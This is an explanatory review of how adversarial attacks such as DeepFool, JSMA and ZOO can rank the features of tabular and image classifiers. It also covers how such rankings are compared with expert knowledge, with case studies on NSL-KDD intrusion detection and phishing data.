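A neural network's sensitivity to each feature, unlike a linear classifier's, varies from record to record and along the path of an attack. DeepFool handles this by approximating the classifier near the record with a linear one, taking the smallest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeating from the new point until the label changes. It then adds up the steps and stretches the total by 2% to make sure the perturbation crosses the classifier's boundary. Its ranking therefore combines sensitivities from several points.

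Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may miss the smallest perturbation. Even so, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations of images were about five times as large on average as this procedure's. Part of this gap comes from the choice of norm, because the comparison used L2 for both attacks, and the fast gradient sign method does not try to keep L2 small.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) illustrates the variation between records with a small network trained to output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 increases the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input is close to 0, small changes barely affect the output. The network treats its two inputs almost symmetrically, so when the second input is 1, the output should be just as sensitive to the first. Averaging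 over records in which one input is 1 would therefore rank the other input higher, but neither ranking would mean that the network relies more on that input overall.

The attack direction also affects the ranking, for the same reason. Reversing an L2 attack on a two-class linear model changes only the signs of the feature changes, provided that the records are equally far from the boundary and no limits apply. In a nonlinear model, the reversed attack starts from a different region, where the model has different sensitivities. On medical records, the order of some features reversed, as a later section describes.

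### Picking a few features at a time

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* also introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, contrasts JSMA, which reduces the number of features changed, with DeepFool, which reduces the size of the changes.

In its basic form, JSMA calculates how much a small increase in each feature would raise the output for the target class and how much it would lower the total output for the other classes. It discards features for which either effect has the wrong sign, multiplies the two effects for each remaining feature, and changes the feature with the highest product by a fixed amount. It then recalculates the effects and chooses again.

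On handwritten digits, few single pixels met both conditions, so the attack searched for pairs. In the paper's example, increasing one pixel raises the target output at a rate of 5 but also raises the other outputs at a rate of 0.1. Increasing a second pixel lowers the other outputs at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target output at a rate of 0.5. The two pixels meet the conditions only as a pair, with combined rates of 4.5 for the target output and −5.9 for the others. A feature can therefore enter the ranking because it was paired with another that offset its unwanted effect.

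The attack raised each chosen pixel to the maximum in one step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then removed it from the search. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Since each changed pixel ended at 1, the size of its change was 1 minus its original value. Ranking pixels by the size of this change would therefore put those with the lowest original values first, regardless of how sensitive the model was to them. For this kind of attack, it makes more sense to rank features by how often or how early the attack selects them.

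In the linear example, suppose a one-at-a-time attack lowers each selected feature by 1.5 and then removes it from the search. It picks x₁, which lowers the score to 1.5, and then x₂, which moves the score past the boundary. The two features tie in the ranking because both changed by 1.5, and x₃ is unchanged. If the attack instead uses steps of 0.5 and keeps features in the search, it picks x₁ four times and reproduces the L1 result.

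The ranking also depends on whether the attack may raise or lower features. An attack that can only raise them would have nothing to change in the linear example, because all the weights are positive and the score has to fall. On the digits, increasing pixels succeeded in 97.1% of cases and decreasing them in 64.7%. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) proposes a version that doesn't require choosing the direction or a target class in advance.

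### Three models, four datasets and five attacks

The examples so far assume that the attack succeeds at what it is trying to do. In a larger study, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show that it may not. They tested three kinds of classifier: a small neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). Their datasets were

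- phishing web addresses, with 48 features,
- UNSW-NB15, network traffic with 43 features,
- NF-ToN-IoT, traffic from connected devices with 10 features, and
- HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic with 83 features.

They standardised every feature and let each attack change it by at most 0.3 standard deviations.

The neural network has gradients, so the experiments used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent on it, but only for the first two datasets. The tree models have no usable gradients, so the experiments used three attacks that only query the model. ZOO changes one feature at a time by a small amount and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in loss. Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that increase the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label. It finds the decision boundary by binary search and estimates the boundary's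 direction from random samples.

Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the budget rises from 0 to 0.3, so a high value means the attack did little damage.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
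| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable under ZOO, with an index of 0.980, but its index under Square Attack is 0.362. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the difference to the piecewise constant output of trees, which stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Suppose a tree separates connections longer than 10 seconds from shorter ones. For a connection of 8 seconds, ZOO might test 8.001 and find no change in the loss, so it estimates a gradient of zero, even though a duration of 10.1 could change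 the answer. Because almost all its estimates are near zero, ZOO moves the features in an effectively random direction. Square Attack takes larger steps and needs no gradient.

The quality of a feature ranking depends on the perturbations used to compute it. Rajhans and Khawarey did not compute attack rankings, but if we ranked XGBoost's features by ZOO's changes on the phishing data, the order would mostly reflect noise. Keeping only the records whose label changed would leave almost no data.

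More computation did not help ZOO on that dataset. In separate tests, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 as the share of features that ZOO examined rose from 12% to 100%, and at 0.920 as the number of steps rose from 20 to 200. The random forest's index fell slightly in both tests. The random forest averages many trees, which makes its output smoother and makes it easier for ZOO to estimate how the output changes with each feature.

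The values in the table come from single runs, and the attacks had different query limits. On the phishing data, ZOO failed even though it could make 980 queries per record at each budget, against 150 for Square Attack, so the difference in limits cannot explain its failure. Query limits are a bigger problem for HopSkipJump, which had few queries for so many features and was run on 120 records instead of 300. Repeating the main comparison with five random seeds gave convincing evidence that the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is real. The average gap was between 0.534 and 0.575 on every dataset, with standard deviations of at most 0.035.

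Their suggestion that ZOO works better with fewer features is less convincing. They base it on the random forest's low index on NF-ToN-IoT, which has 10 features, but the index is even lower on HIKARI-2021, which has 83.

The choice of attack can also affect whether a model appears to have improved. Rajhans and Khawarey retrained XGBoost on phishing data that included examples altered by Square Attack. The index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. Someone who used only ZOO would conclude that retraining had weakened the model.

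A small budget can also exclude features. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least two standard deviations apart. If a tree splits such a feature halfway between them, a change of 0.3 standard deviations cannot cross the threshold, however important the feature is. If the software places the threshold at one of the two values, the slightest change may be enough. Two implementations of the same tree could therefore give the feature very different ranks.

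### Ten steps that fall short

In their earlier study, Rajhans and Khawarey found that projected gradient descent did less damage to the neural network than the fast gradient sign method. This was odd because projected gradient descent takes many steps and ought to be stronger than a single-step attack. On phishing data, at the full budget of 0.3, the network's accuracy was about 0.72 under projected gradient descent and 0.30 under the fast gradient sign method.

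The cause was the step size. The iterative attack had taken ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, which is no more than a third of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarey later tested five step sizes on UNSW-NB15, still with ten steps. The network's index was 0.776 with steps of 0.005, 0.761 with 0.01, 0.724 with 0.02, 0.679 with 0.05 and 0.674 with 0.10, compared with 0.713 for the fast gradient sign method. The iterative attack was stronger once its steps were large enough to use the whole budget.

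In explaining this result, they mistakenly write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget of 0.3, and they wrongly attribute the weakness to small budgets, where the attack has to cut back steps that overshoot the limit. Ten such steps add up to only 0.1, so the attack can fully use small budgets but not larger ones. The same arithmetic applies to any data, so the problem is not specific to standardised tables. Their advice to set the step size by dividing each budget by the number of steps is still sound.

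A stronger attack isn't necessarily better for ranking features. If an attack takes ten steps of 0.03, a feature whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by 0.3. A feature whose gradient changes sign after the sixth step moves 0.18 one way and 0.12 back, so it ends up 0.06 from where it started. The size of the change therefore depends on how consistently the gradient keeps its sign, and all features whose gradients never change sign tie for the top rank.

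### How the attack affects the explanation

Rajhans and Khawarey also averaged SHAP drift, the typical change in a feature's SHAP value, over all features. From this mean drift D(ε) at each budget ε, they defined an explainability stability index:

ESI = 1 − average of D(ε)/D(ε_max) over the budgets from 0 to ε_max.

If drift grows in proportion to the budget, the ratio averages 0.5 and the index is also 0.5. If drift reaches nearly its full size at the smallest budget, the index is close to 0. Doubling the drift at every budget leaves the index unchanged, so a low value shows only that most of the change in the explanation happened at small budgets.

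Under ZOO, XGBoost had a lower index than the random forest on all four datasets, for example 0.111 against 0.287 on phishing. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude from this that an attack too weak to fool XGBoost can still greatly alter its explanation. The index ignores the total amount of drift, so it cannot show that the change was large. The raw drift figures were higher for XGBoost, but its SHAP values were in log-odds and the random forest's were in probabilities, so the two are not comparable.

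This comparison also changed with the attack. Under Square Attack, XGBoost still had the lower index on phishing (0.117 against 0.230) and UNSW-NB15 (0.155 against 0.184). But the models were about equal on NF-ToN-IoT, and XGBoost had the higher index on HIKARI-2021 (0.176 against 0.093). Rajhans and Khawarey call this reversal an artefact of dividing by the maximum drift. They are probably right, but every other comparison uses the same division, including those they accept as evidence that the models differ.

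### What to report with a ranking

Without the settings of the attack, readers cannot tell whether a feature's rank comes from the model or from the search. At a minimum, they need to know

- which records the researcher attacked, how many, in which attack direction, and whether the model had classified them correctly,
- the unit of each feature and the encoding of categories,
- the norm, including any weights, and the limits on each feature,
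- the attack, its target class and starting point, the budget, the step size, the number of steps and the stopping rule, plus the number of queries if the attack has no access to gradients,
- the share of records whose label changed, and whether the ranking includes the failures,
- the formula that combines the changes, and how it orders ties, and
- how much the ranking varies between random seeds.

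Running the same attack code on a linear classifier with known weights would also help. If the weights are 3, 2 and 0.5, the features have no limits, and the input's score is 6 above the boundary, an attack designed to find the smallest L2 perturbation should change the features by about 1.36, 0.91 and 0.23. If it changes all three equally, its ranking of a neural network's features should be rechecked before anyone shows it to an expert.

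## How is a ranking compared with what experts know?

Researchers can compare an attack ranking with expert knowledge only after someone has stated that knowledge in terms of the same features. The criteria for a fit depend on what the experts expected. There is practical demand for such comparisons. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes workshops in which an expert group examined models that predict heart attack risk. Regulators stressed the need to check whether the features behind the predictions fit clinical knowledge.

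### Kinds of expectation

The simplest expert expectation is a list of features that should matter. For iron deficiency, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that clinicians would expect haemoglobin and ferritin to be the most important. The natural comparison is with the features at the top of the attack ranking.

Such a list can also come from reference works. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, took theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. They matched each type of network attack in a dataset to its techniques, and then to the signs by which analysts detect them. This gave ten features for denial of service but none for infiltration or bots. Analysts can detect bots, so that list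 is probably empty because the catalogue entries did not correspond to columns in the dataset.

Experts may also expect a feature to act in a certain direction. For example, a network engineer would expect a normal connection to look more like a flood as count rises and duration falls. This expectation can be compared with the signed change in each feature. The engineer needs to state a separate expectation for each attack direction. A reader using Marino and colleagues' charts has to reverse the signs before making the comparison.

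Some knowledge concerns relations between features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give several examples for network traffic:

- Durations cannot be negative.
- The maximum packet length is at least the mean, which is at least the minimum.
- Flags that exist only in the TCP protocol are zero for other protocols.
- The range of packet lengths equals the maximum minus the minimum.

A ranking lists features one at a time, so it can't be checked against rules about how features relate to each other. Researchers instead have to count how many perturbed records break each rule, or check whether features that should change together did. For example, if an attack raises the maximum packet length without changing the minimum or the range, the record is inconsistent, even if an engineer would have ranked all three features highly.

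Finally, experts can list features that should be irrelevant, such as the number of pets in the loan example. The comparison then uses the rank of those features or their share of the total change. The fast gradient sign method is unsuitable for this comparison because it changes all features by the same amount.

Features that help define the label need a separate list. *Explainable machine learning for diagnosing severe Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia in children* excluded the variables that define severe disease so that its ranking would not simply recover the definition.

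The expert ranking also has to measure the same property as the attack ranking. A physician asked which features are "important" may name those that best separate typical patients, whereas an L2 attack on standardised features measures something closer to the classifier's sensitivity to each feature. It would be better to ask a network engineer, for example, which features, if changed by one standard deviation, would do most to make a typical normal connection look like a flood.

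### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations of a prediction disagree. Of these, 21 counted different top features as disagreement, 19 counted opposite directions of effect, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. Twenty-four thought that raw importance values from different methods were not comparable. Expert opinions are not comparable with those values either, because experts do not give them in standard deviations. Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into measures for comparing explanation methods, and these measures work equally well for comparing an expert with an attack.

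In this invented example, an engineer ranks six features for the direction from "normal" to "attack", and an adversarial attack produces a second ranking of the same features. The hostile traffic is a flood of connections.

| Feature | Engineer's rank | Expected change | Attack's rank | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | 1 | up | 2 | up |
| duration | 2 | down | 1 | down |
| error rate | 3 | up | 5 | down |
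| logged_in | 4 | down | 3 | down |
| bytes sent | 5 | down | 6 | down |
| num_root | 6 | none | 4 | up |

- **Top-k overlap** is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. For k = 3, the lists share count and duration, so the overlap is 2/3. Some studies use Jaccard similarity instead, which divides by the number of features in either list and gives 2/4.
- **Sign agreement** counts only the shared features that have the same direction, and also divides by k. Here it is 2/3. If the attack had lengthened duration, it would be 1/3.
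- **Rank correlation** compares the whole order. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the example, the squared differences add up to 12, so ρ is 0.66.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 11 of 15 in the example.

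Sign agreement covers only the attack's top three features, so it leaves out the error rate, which moved opposite to the expected direction. Checking every feature with an expected direction gives 4 matches out of 5. *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations* uses this broader count to compare two explanation methods with each other, rather than with experts, on data about joint replacement surgery. The directions matched for 18 of 20 predictors. If each match were a coin flip, a result at least this good would occur about 0.02% of the time. Weighting the predictors by importance raised the agreement from 90% to 97.8%, because the two mismatched predictors had little effect on the model.

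Rank correlation and top-k overlap can differ widely for the same rankings. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared how different models ranked 47 features. The correlations between models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average Jaccard similarity of their top-five lists was only 0.44, or about three shared features. The high correlations came mostly from features that barely mattered, which the models ranked similarly. An expert's ranking could likewise correlate highly with an attack's because both put forty obviously useless features at the bottom. When the researchers retrained the tree-based models, the top five stayed fairly stable, but noise among the unimportant features lowered the full correlation. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

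Ties are also a problem, especially for sparse attacks that leave most features unchanged. The formula for ρ above assumes no ties. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) uses a measure designed for top-k lists with ties. This measure adds up the differences in position and rescales the total so that 1 means full agreement. According to the paper, scores can also be practically identical without being exactly tied. Sorting such scores produces a meaningless order.

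### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose an expert and an attack each name 5 of 20 features at random. Each of the expert's features has a 5/20 chance of being on the attack's list, so the lists share 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 features on average. The probability that they share exactly m is

C(5, m) × C(15, 5 − m) / C(20, 5),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Features shared | Probability |
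|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | less than 0.01% |

An overlap of 60% or more, meaning at least three matching features, occurs by chance 7.3% of the time, or about once in 14 attempts. A researcher who tried ten independent combinations of attack and settings would have a 53% chance of seeing such an overlap at least once by luck alone.

Chance agreement is much higher when there are few features. In the six-feature example, two random top-three lists share at least two features half the time. Krishna and colleagues compared top-five lists on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that has only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, so their overlap is at least 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. This helps explain why top-k overlap was higher than most of the other measures on COMPAS.

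Alquliti and colleagues' results are also easier to interpret with a chance baseline, which they don't report. They computed SHAP rankings for three intrusion detectors and measured precision, the share of the top k features that were on the expected list, and recall, the share of the expected list that appeared in the top k. For k = 5, precision and recall were 0.30 and 0.18 for a neural network, 0.17 and 0.09 for a hybrid network, and 0.09 and 0.04 for a random forest. A random list's expected recall is k divided by the number of features. Their dataset, CICIDS2017, usually has 78 features, so chance recall is about 0.064 for k = 5. The neural network's recall was roughly three times that, and the random forest's was slightly below it.

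The attack types with empty lists complicate this comparison because they can only score zero. If they make up two of the six types in the average, chance recall falls to about 0.04 for k = 5 and 0.09 for k = 10. The random forest's recall was 0.04 and 0.06, which is still no better than chance. For k = 40, all three detectors had a recall of at least 0.63, but a random list of 40 features would include about half of any expected list.

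### Writing the expectation down first

These calculations assume that the expert's list does not depend on the attack's results, which is not true when researchers look at a finished plot and decide that it makes sense. For example, *Identifying predictors of student depression through validated machine learning pipelines* ranks suicidal thoughts first, followed by academic pressure, financial stress, age, hours of work or study, diet, satisfaction with studies and grades. The paper calls this ranking "clinically coherent" and cites known risk factors in support. It also argues, reasonably, that a ranking which contradicts established knowledge is a warning sign. But if diet had come second, a reason for that would have been easy to find too. Without a statement of which rankings would have been incoherent, it is hard to see how this one could have failed. The 2018 attack studies also relied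 on informal checks, as later sections describe.

Experts should therefore write down their expectations before they see the ranking, and preferably before anyone runs the attack. For each attack direction, they should list the features they expect to matter, how they expect those features to change, and which features they expect to be irrelevant. The researchers should choose k, the agreement measure and the attack's settings at the same time, because changing any of these later could improve the agreement.

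Warren and Moustafa (2026), in *Functional and Clinical*, trained a neural network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, with 52 participants in total. The network used four brain images and six clinical scores, mostly from tests of memory and daily functioning. They excluded the tests that physicians had used to make the diagnosis. They ranked the features by randomising each in turn and measuring the network's error. They had hypothesised that the clinical scores would appear in the top half of the ranking, but the results did not support this. The perturbations were random rather than adversarial, because they were not chosen to fool the network.

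They rejected the hypothesis because the importance of the scores depended on the diagnosis. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, ranked first of the six scores for healthy participants but last for patients. The correlation between the two groups' rankings is −0.94, an almost complete reversal that averaging over both groups would have hidden.

The hypothesis that all six clinical scores would rank in the top half was also poorly specified. If the ranking covered the network's ten inputs, the hypothesis had to fail, because the top half has only five places. If it covered the 70 values that enter the network's final layers, a random ranking would have put all six scores in the top 35 only about 1% of the time. Yet a clinical score was the most important feature in both groups, so a hypothesis that one would rank first in each group would have succeeded. Accuracy was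 also 90% with the scores, compared with 58% without them. Experts can avoid this problem by checking in advance that their expectation could either succeed or fail.

### Asking several experts

A single expert may be wrong or have unusual views, so researchers should ask several, without letting them confer. Comparing every pair of 20 features takes 190 judgements, whereas ranking them takes 19 choices. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026) makes this comparison for any number of features. Experts who know only some of the features can rank just those.

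Researchers then need to report how well the experts agree with each other. One common measure is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. In *TabAgent* (2026), a study of classifiers that replace parts of AI agents, three annotators independently ranked 15 to 25 features by importance for shortlisting an agent's options. Their W was 0.76. This is well above chance, but less impressive than it looks, because three random rankings have an average W of 1/3, not 0. Ignoring ties, a W of 0.76 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 between pairs of annotators.

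That correlation is a baseline for judging how closely an attack's ranking matches the experts' rankings. If the experts correlate at 0.64 with each other, an attack ranking that correlates at 0.6 with theirs is about as close to them as they are to one another, whereas it would be a clear mismatch if they correlated at 0.9. *TabAgent* does not make this comparison for an attack, since it reports SHAP values beside the annotators' rankings.

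Other studies use panels only after the ranking exists. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, three specialists independently judged whether the factors in a model's top-ten lists were clinically plausible for each patient. They didn't know which model had produced a list or how high the predicted risk was. A factor passed if at least two specialists accepted it. The study measured agreement between the specialists with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A blinded panel is much better than having authors judge their own plot, but accepting a factor is easier than predicting it. Even if each specialist accepted factors at random 70% of the time, 78% would pass under the two-out-of-three rule. Specialists who only review a list of ten also can't name an important factor that is missing.

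### Retrained models, random perturbations and untrained models

A model's ranking can also change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) retrained a classifier of breast tumours to obtain 50 models and compared their SHAP rankings. Two almost interchangeable measurements of size, the worst perimeter and the worst area, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. An expert who ranked one above the other would agree with about half the models, whatever the reason for the choice. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) studied models that interpret traffic scenes and found that their rankings differed even though they performed about equally well, with an average W of 0.32 among one kind of model and 0.07 among another. Researchers should therefore train the model several times and report how much its agreement with the experts varies.

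Ranking groups of related features can help when the ranks of individual features are uncertain. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* reports that age ranked first in nearly all resamples of the data, but body mass index, 12th of 20, could plausibly rank anywhere from 8th to 20th. The study also added up importance within groups, such as demographic variables and body measurements, so that the way importance was divided among correlated features mattered less. Experts may also find groups easier to rank. However, adding up the changes favours groups with many features, so the chance baseline has to account for group size.

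The simple baseline for 5 of 20 features assumes that every list is equally likely. However, the limits on the features and the encoding of categories can make an attack favour some features even if the model has learned nothing. To find out how much of the agreement comes from these effects, researchers can replace the attack with random perturbations of the same total size and repeat the procedure many times. They should keep the records, units, limits, rounding and scoring formula the same.

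Researchers should also attack an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. El-Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier sanity checks that test whether explanations depend on the model and on the labels. A random forest has no untrained version, but researchers can train one on shuffled labels instead. Suppose the trained model's attack ranking shares four of its top five features with the experts' top five, and the rankings from untrained models share 2.5 on average. Training then accounts for 1.5 of the shared features, much less than the 2.75 they would get by subtracting the average of 1.25 for random rankings.

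These baseline rankings would also improve a panel review. Specialists could judge a mix of rankings from the trained model, untrained models and random perturbations, without knowing which was which. If they accepted all the rankings about equally often, their approval of the trained model's ranking would be weak evidence about that model.

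## Did the rankings match expert knowledge in network security?

Marino and colleagues write that their explanations of a detector's errors "match expert knowledge". This is plausible for the features they emphasise, but they didn't record expert expectations before running the search or measure agreement afterwards. Later studies of network traffic and phishing also omit these steps.

### False alarms on NSL-KDD

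NSL-KDD contains normal connections and four families of attack. Marino and colleagues kept the normal connections and two of the attack families, denial of service and probes (scans for weaknesses). They dropped the two families in which an intruder gains access to a machine or extra privileges on it. This left 124,926 records for training and 16,557 for testing. They trained a linear classifier and a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. The linear classifier had a test accuracy of 0.936, misclassifying about 1,060 records, and the network had a test accuracy of 0.955, misclassifying about 745. Marino and colleagues do not report how many of these errors were false alarms.

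For each error, the search found a nearby record that the classifier labelled correctly. The corrections were small. When Marino and colleagues plotted the network's errors in two dimensions, the corrected records covered the originals.

The table lists the features the paper names for normal connections mislabelled as denial of service. The last column gives the reasoning a network engineer might offer, which is not from the paper.

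| Feature | False alarms compared with their corrected versions | Would an engineer expect this of a flood? |
|---|---|---|
| count and dst_host_count (connections to the same host or address) | higher | Yes, a flood opens many connections to its target |
| duration | lower | Yes, if the requests are brief or the connections never complete |
| logged_in and is_guest_login | lower | Yes, flooding a server does not require an account |
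| num_root | lower | Yes, but most normal connections involve no root operations either |
| dst_host_same_src_port_rate (share of connections from one source port) | higher | Only if the flooding tool reuses its port |
| diff_srv_rate (share of connections to different services) | lower | Yes, if the flood targets one service |
| dst_host_srv_count (connections to the same destination port) | lower | No, if the flood targets one service |

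An engineer who pictured a flood against a single web server would have predicted the second-to-last row correctly but not the last. Both results can be true of the data because the two features cover different stretches of traffic, but the paper does not discuss this mismatch.

The linear classifier and the neural network gave similar explanations, but they learned from the same records, so their agreement is not independent support. The linear classifier's chart also shows little about what was unusual in the individual connections it misclassified. If the search weights all standardised features equally, the smallest change that corrects a linear classifier's false alarm is proportional to the difference between its weights for "normal" and its weights for "denial of service". The correction then has the same direction for every false alarm, unless a feature reaches its limit or the "probe"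 class interferes. The chart would therefore look much the same for any other set of connections that the classifier labels as denial of service. It mostly shows what the classifier treats as a sign of a flood, which is still useful to know.

### Floods labelled as normal

For the reverse error, Marino and colleagues report that the missed floods had lower error rates and more successful logins than their corrected versions. An analyst would expect both differences. A common kind of flood starts connections without completing them, which the monitoring software records as errors. A flood that completes its connections, for example by requesting large web pages, produces few errors and looks more like heavy legitimate traffic.

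The summaries of the two directions have only the login features in common, although reversing the direction for a linear classifier should keep the same features and reverse their signs. The range limits may partly explain this. An error rate of zero cannot fall, so the search could not use it to correct a false alarm, even if the classifier is very sensitive to it. The search also could not shorten a missed flood whose duration was already zero to make it look more like an attack. Marino and colleagues may also have mentioned only the features that were easiest to interpret, since they discuss this direction in two sentences.

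### What counted as a match

According to Marino and colleagues, a human expert would consider many connections, short durations and few logins typical of denial of service. They present the low share of connections to different services instead as an example of how the charts can "extract knowledge" about what the model has learned. But an engineer could easily have predicted that result too. Without a list of expectations, they could count an expected feature as confirmation and a less obvious one as a discovery, and no result would have counted against the model.

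The paper's claim about typical behaviour covers five of the nine features in the table. If each feature had been equally likely to point either way, at least five would have pointed the expected way half the time. This baseline is crude, because features such as count and dst_host_count tend to move together, and too harsh, because an engineer would probably have named count and duration without seeing the charts. The agreement is likely to be better than chance, but the paper gives no way to tell how much better.

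A comparison group of correctly classified normal connections would have helped in interpreting duration. All the false alarms had a duration of zero, and the paper concludes that the classifier treats this as a sign of an attack. NSL-KDD records duration in whole seconds, so an ordinary web request that takes half a second also has a duration of zero. Zero duration would not distinguish the false alarms from correctly classified normal connections if most of those had zero duration too. The paper plots durations only for the false alarms and their corrected versions.

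The interpretation of the categorical features has a similar weakness. Most of the false alarms used a service labelled "private", and the search changed the service in almost all of them. It never changed the protocol type, which Marino and colleagues take as a sign that the protocol is irrelevant to the error. But changing the service may have been enough to correct the label, even if the classifier was also sensitive to the protocol.

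All of these errors occurred on unaltered traffic. Marino and colleagues leave deliberate deception to later work.

### Deliberate attacks on the same data

Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, studied attempts to deceive intrusion detectors on the NSL-KDD dataset and examined the roles of individual features. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Wang attacked a multilayer perceptron with the fast gradient sign method, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The detector's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.44 under the fast gradient sign method, 0.5 under JSMA and 0.80 under the Carlini and Wagner attack. For a two-class detector, the AUC is the probability that it scores a random hostile record higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy in detecting denial of service fell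 from 93% to 24%.

The review reports that the attacks mainly used seven features and that these need better protection. It does not name them, so we cannot tell from the review whether Wang's attacks and Marino and colleagues' corrections involve the same features. The seven-feature finding probably depends mostly on the more selective attacks, since the fast gradient sign method produces ties in the ranking.

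Marino and colleagues used expert knowledge to check whether the features made sense as signs of a flood, whereas Wang used it to discuss how an attacker could change each of the seven features in practice. Wang considered JSMA the most realistic of the attacks because it changes only a few features. A feature can be a clear sign of a flood but impractical to change, or the reverse. For example, the number of connections to one host is an obvious sign of a flood, but an attacker who reduces it also weakens the flood.

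Even so, Wang's experiments changed rows of feature values, not the traffic itself. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) classifies them among attacks that do not produce traffic with those values.

### Phishing pages

In a February 2026 study, Rajhans and Khawarey ranked the features that a neural network used to label web pages as phishing or legitimate. Phishing pages are fakes that trick people into giving away passwords or other private information. The network's accuracy was about 0.91. The researchers calculated each feature's mean absolute gradient and SHAP drift on 256 random test pages.

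Their examples of features with high gradients are

- InsecureForms, which records whether a form on the page submits data without encryption,
- NumDash, the number of dashes in the address, and
- FrequentDomainNameMismatch, which records whether most links on the page lead to a different domain.

The paper gives two examples of features with high SHAP drift. PctExtResourceUrls is the share of images, scripts and other resources that a page loads from other domains. PctExtNullSelfRedirectHyperlinksRT reflects the share of links that are empty, lead back to the page or lead to other domains.

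The paper states that the two groups overlap and that features with high sensitivity "correspond closely" to those with high drift. It gives no overlap score or correlation, and none of its five example features is listed in both groups. The complete lists may still overlap, but some overlap would occur by chance. The paper gives 30 features for its phishing data, and two random lists of 10 from those 30 would share 3.3 on average. Rajhans and Khawarey's later study gives 48 features for its phishing data, which would lower the average to 2.1.

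A large overlap would also be less informative than the paper suggests. Rajhans and Khawarey take it as evidence that errors and unstable explanations occur together. But their attacks move features by similar amounts, and in the toy linear classifier, the two scores ranked the features in the same order under that condition. Some of the overlap in a neural network would therefore follow from how the two scores are defined. Features that rank highly on only one list would be more interesting, because they could show where the model's behaviour is far from linear.

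Rajhans and Khawarey do not compare either list with expert expectations. A security analyst could find a reason for every feature they name, because phishing pages collect passwords through forms, use dashes to build addresses that resemble a bank's, and often copy the bank's links and load its logo from the bank's own server. The analyst could also doubt some of the features, because many phishing pages now use encryption, legitimate news sites put long headlines with dashes in their addresses, and ordinary pages often load scripts from other domains. Rajhans and Khawarey also average the absolute values of the gradients, so the ranking does not show whether more dashes made a page look more or less like phishing.

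The study also covers network intrusions, using the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The paper's stated contributions include key features for both kinds of model, but it names only phishing features.

### Why NSL-KDD is dated

*Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) describes NSL-KDD as a repaired version of KDD Cup 99, a dataset from a 1999 competition. The original had so many redundant records that they biased classifiers towards the most frequent records. NSL-KDD, released in 2009, removed the redundant records and rebalanced the classes but kept the old traffic and the same kinds of features.

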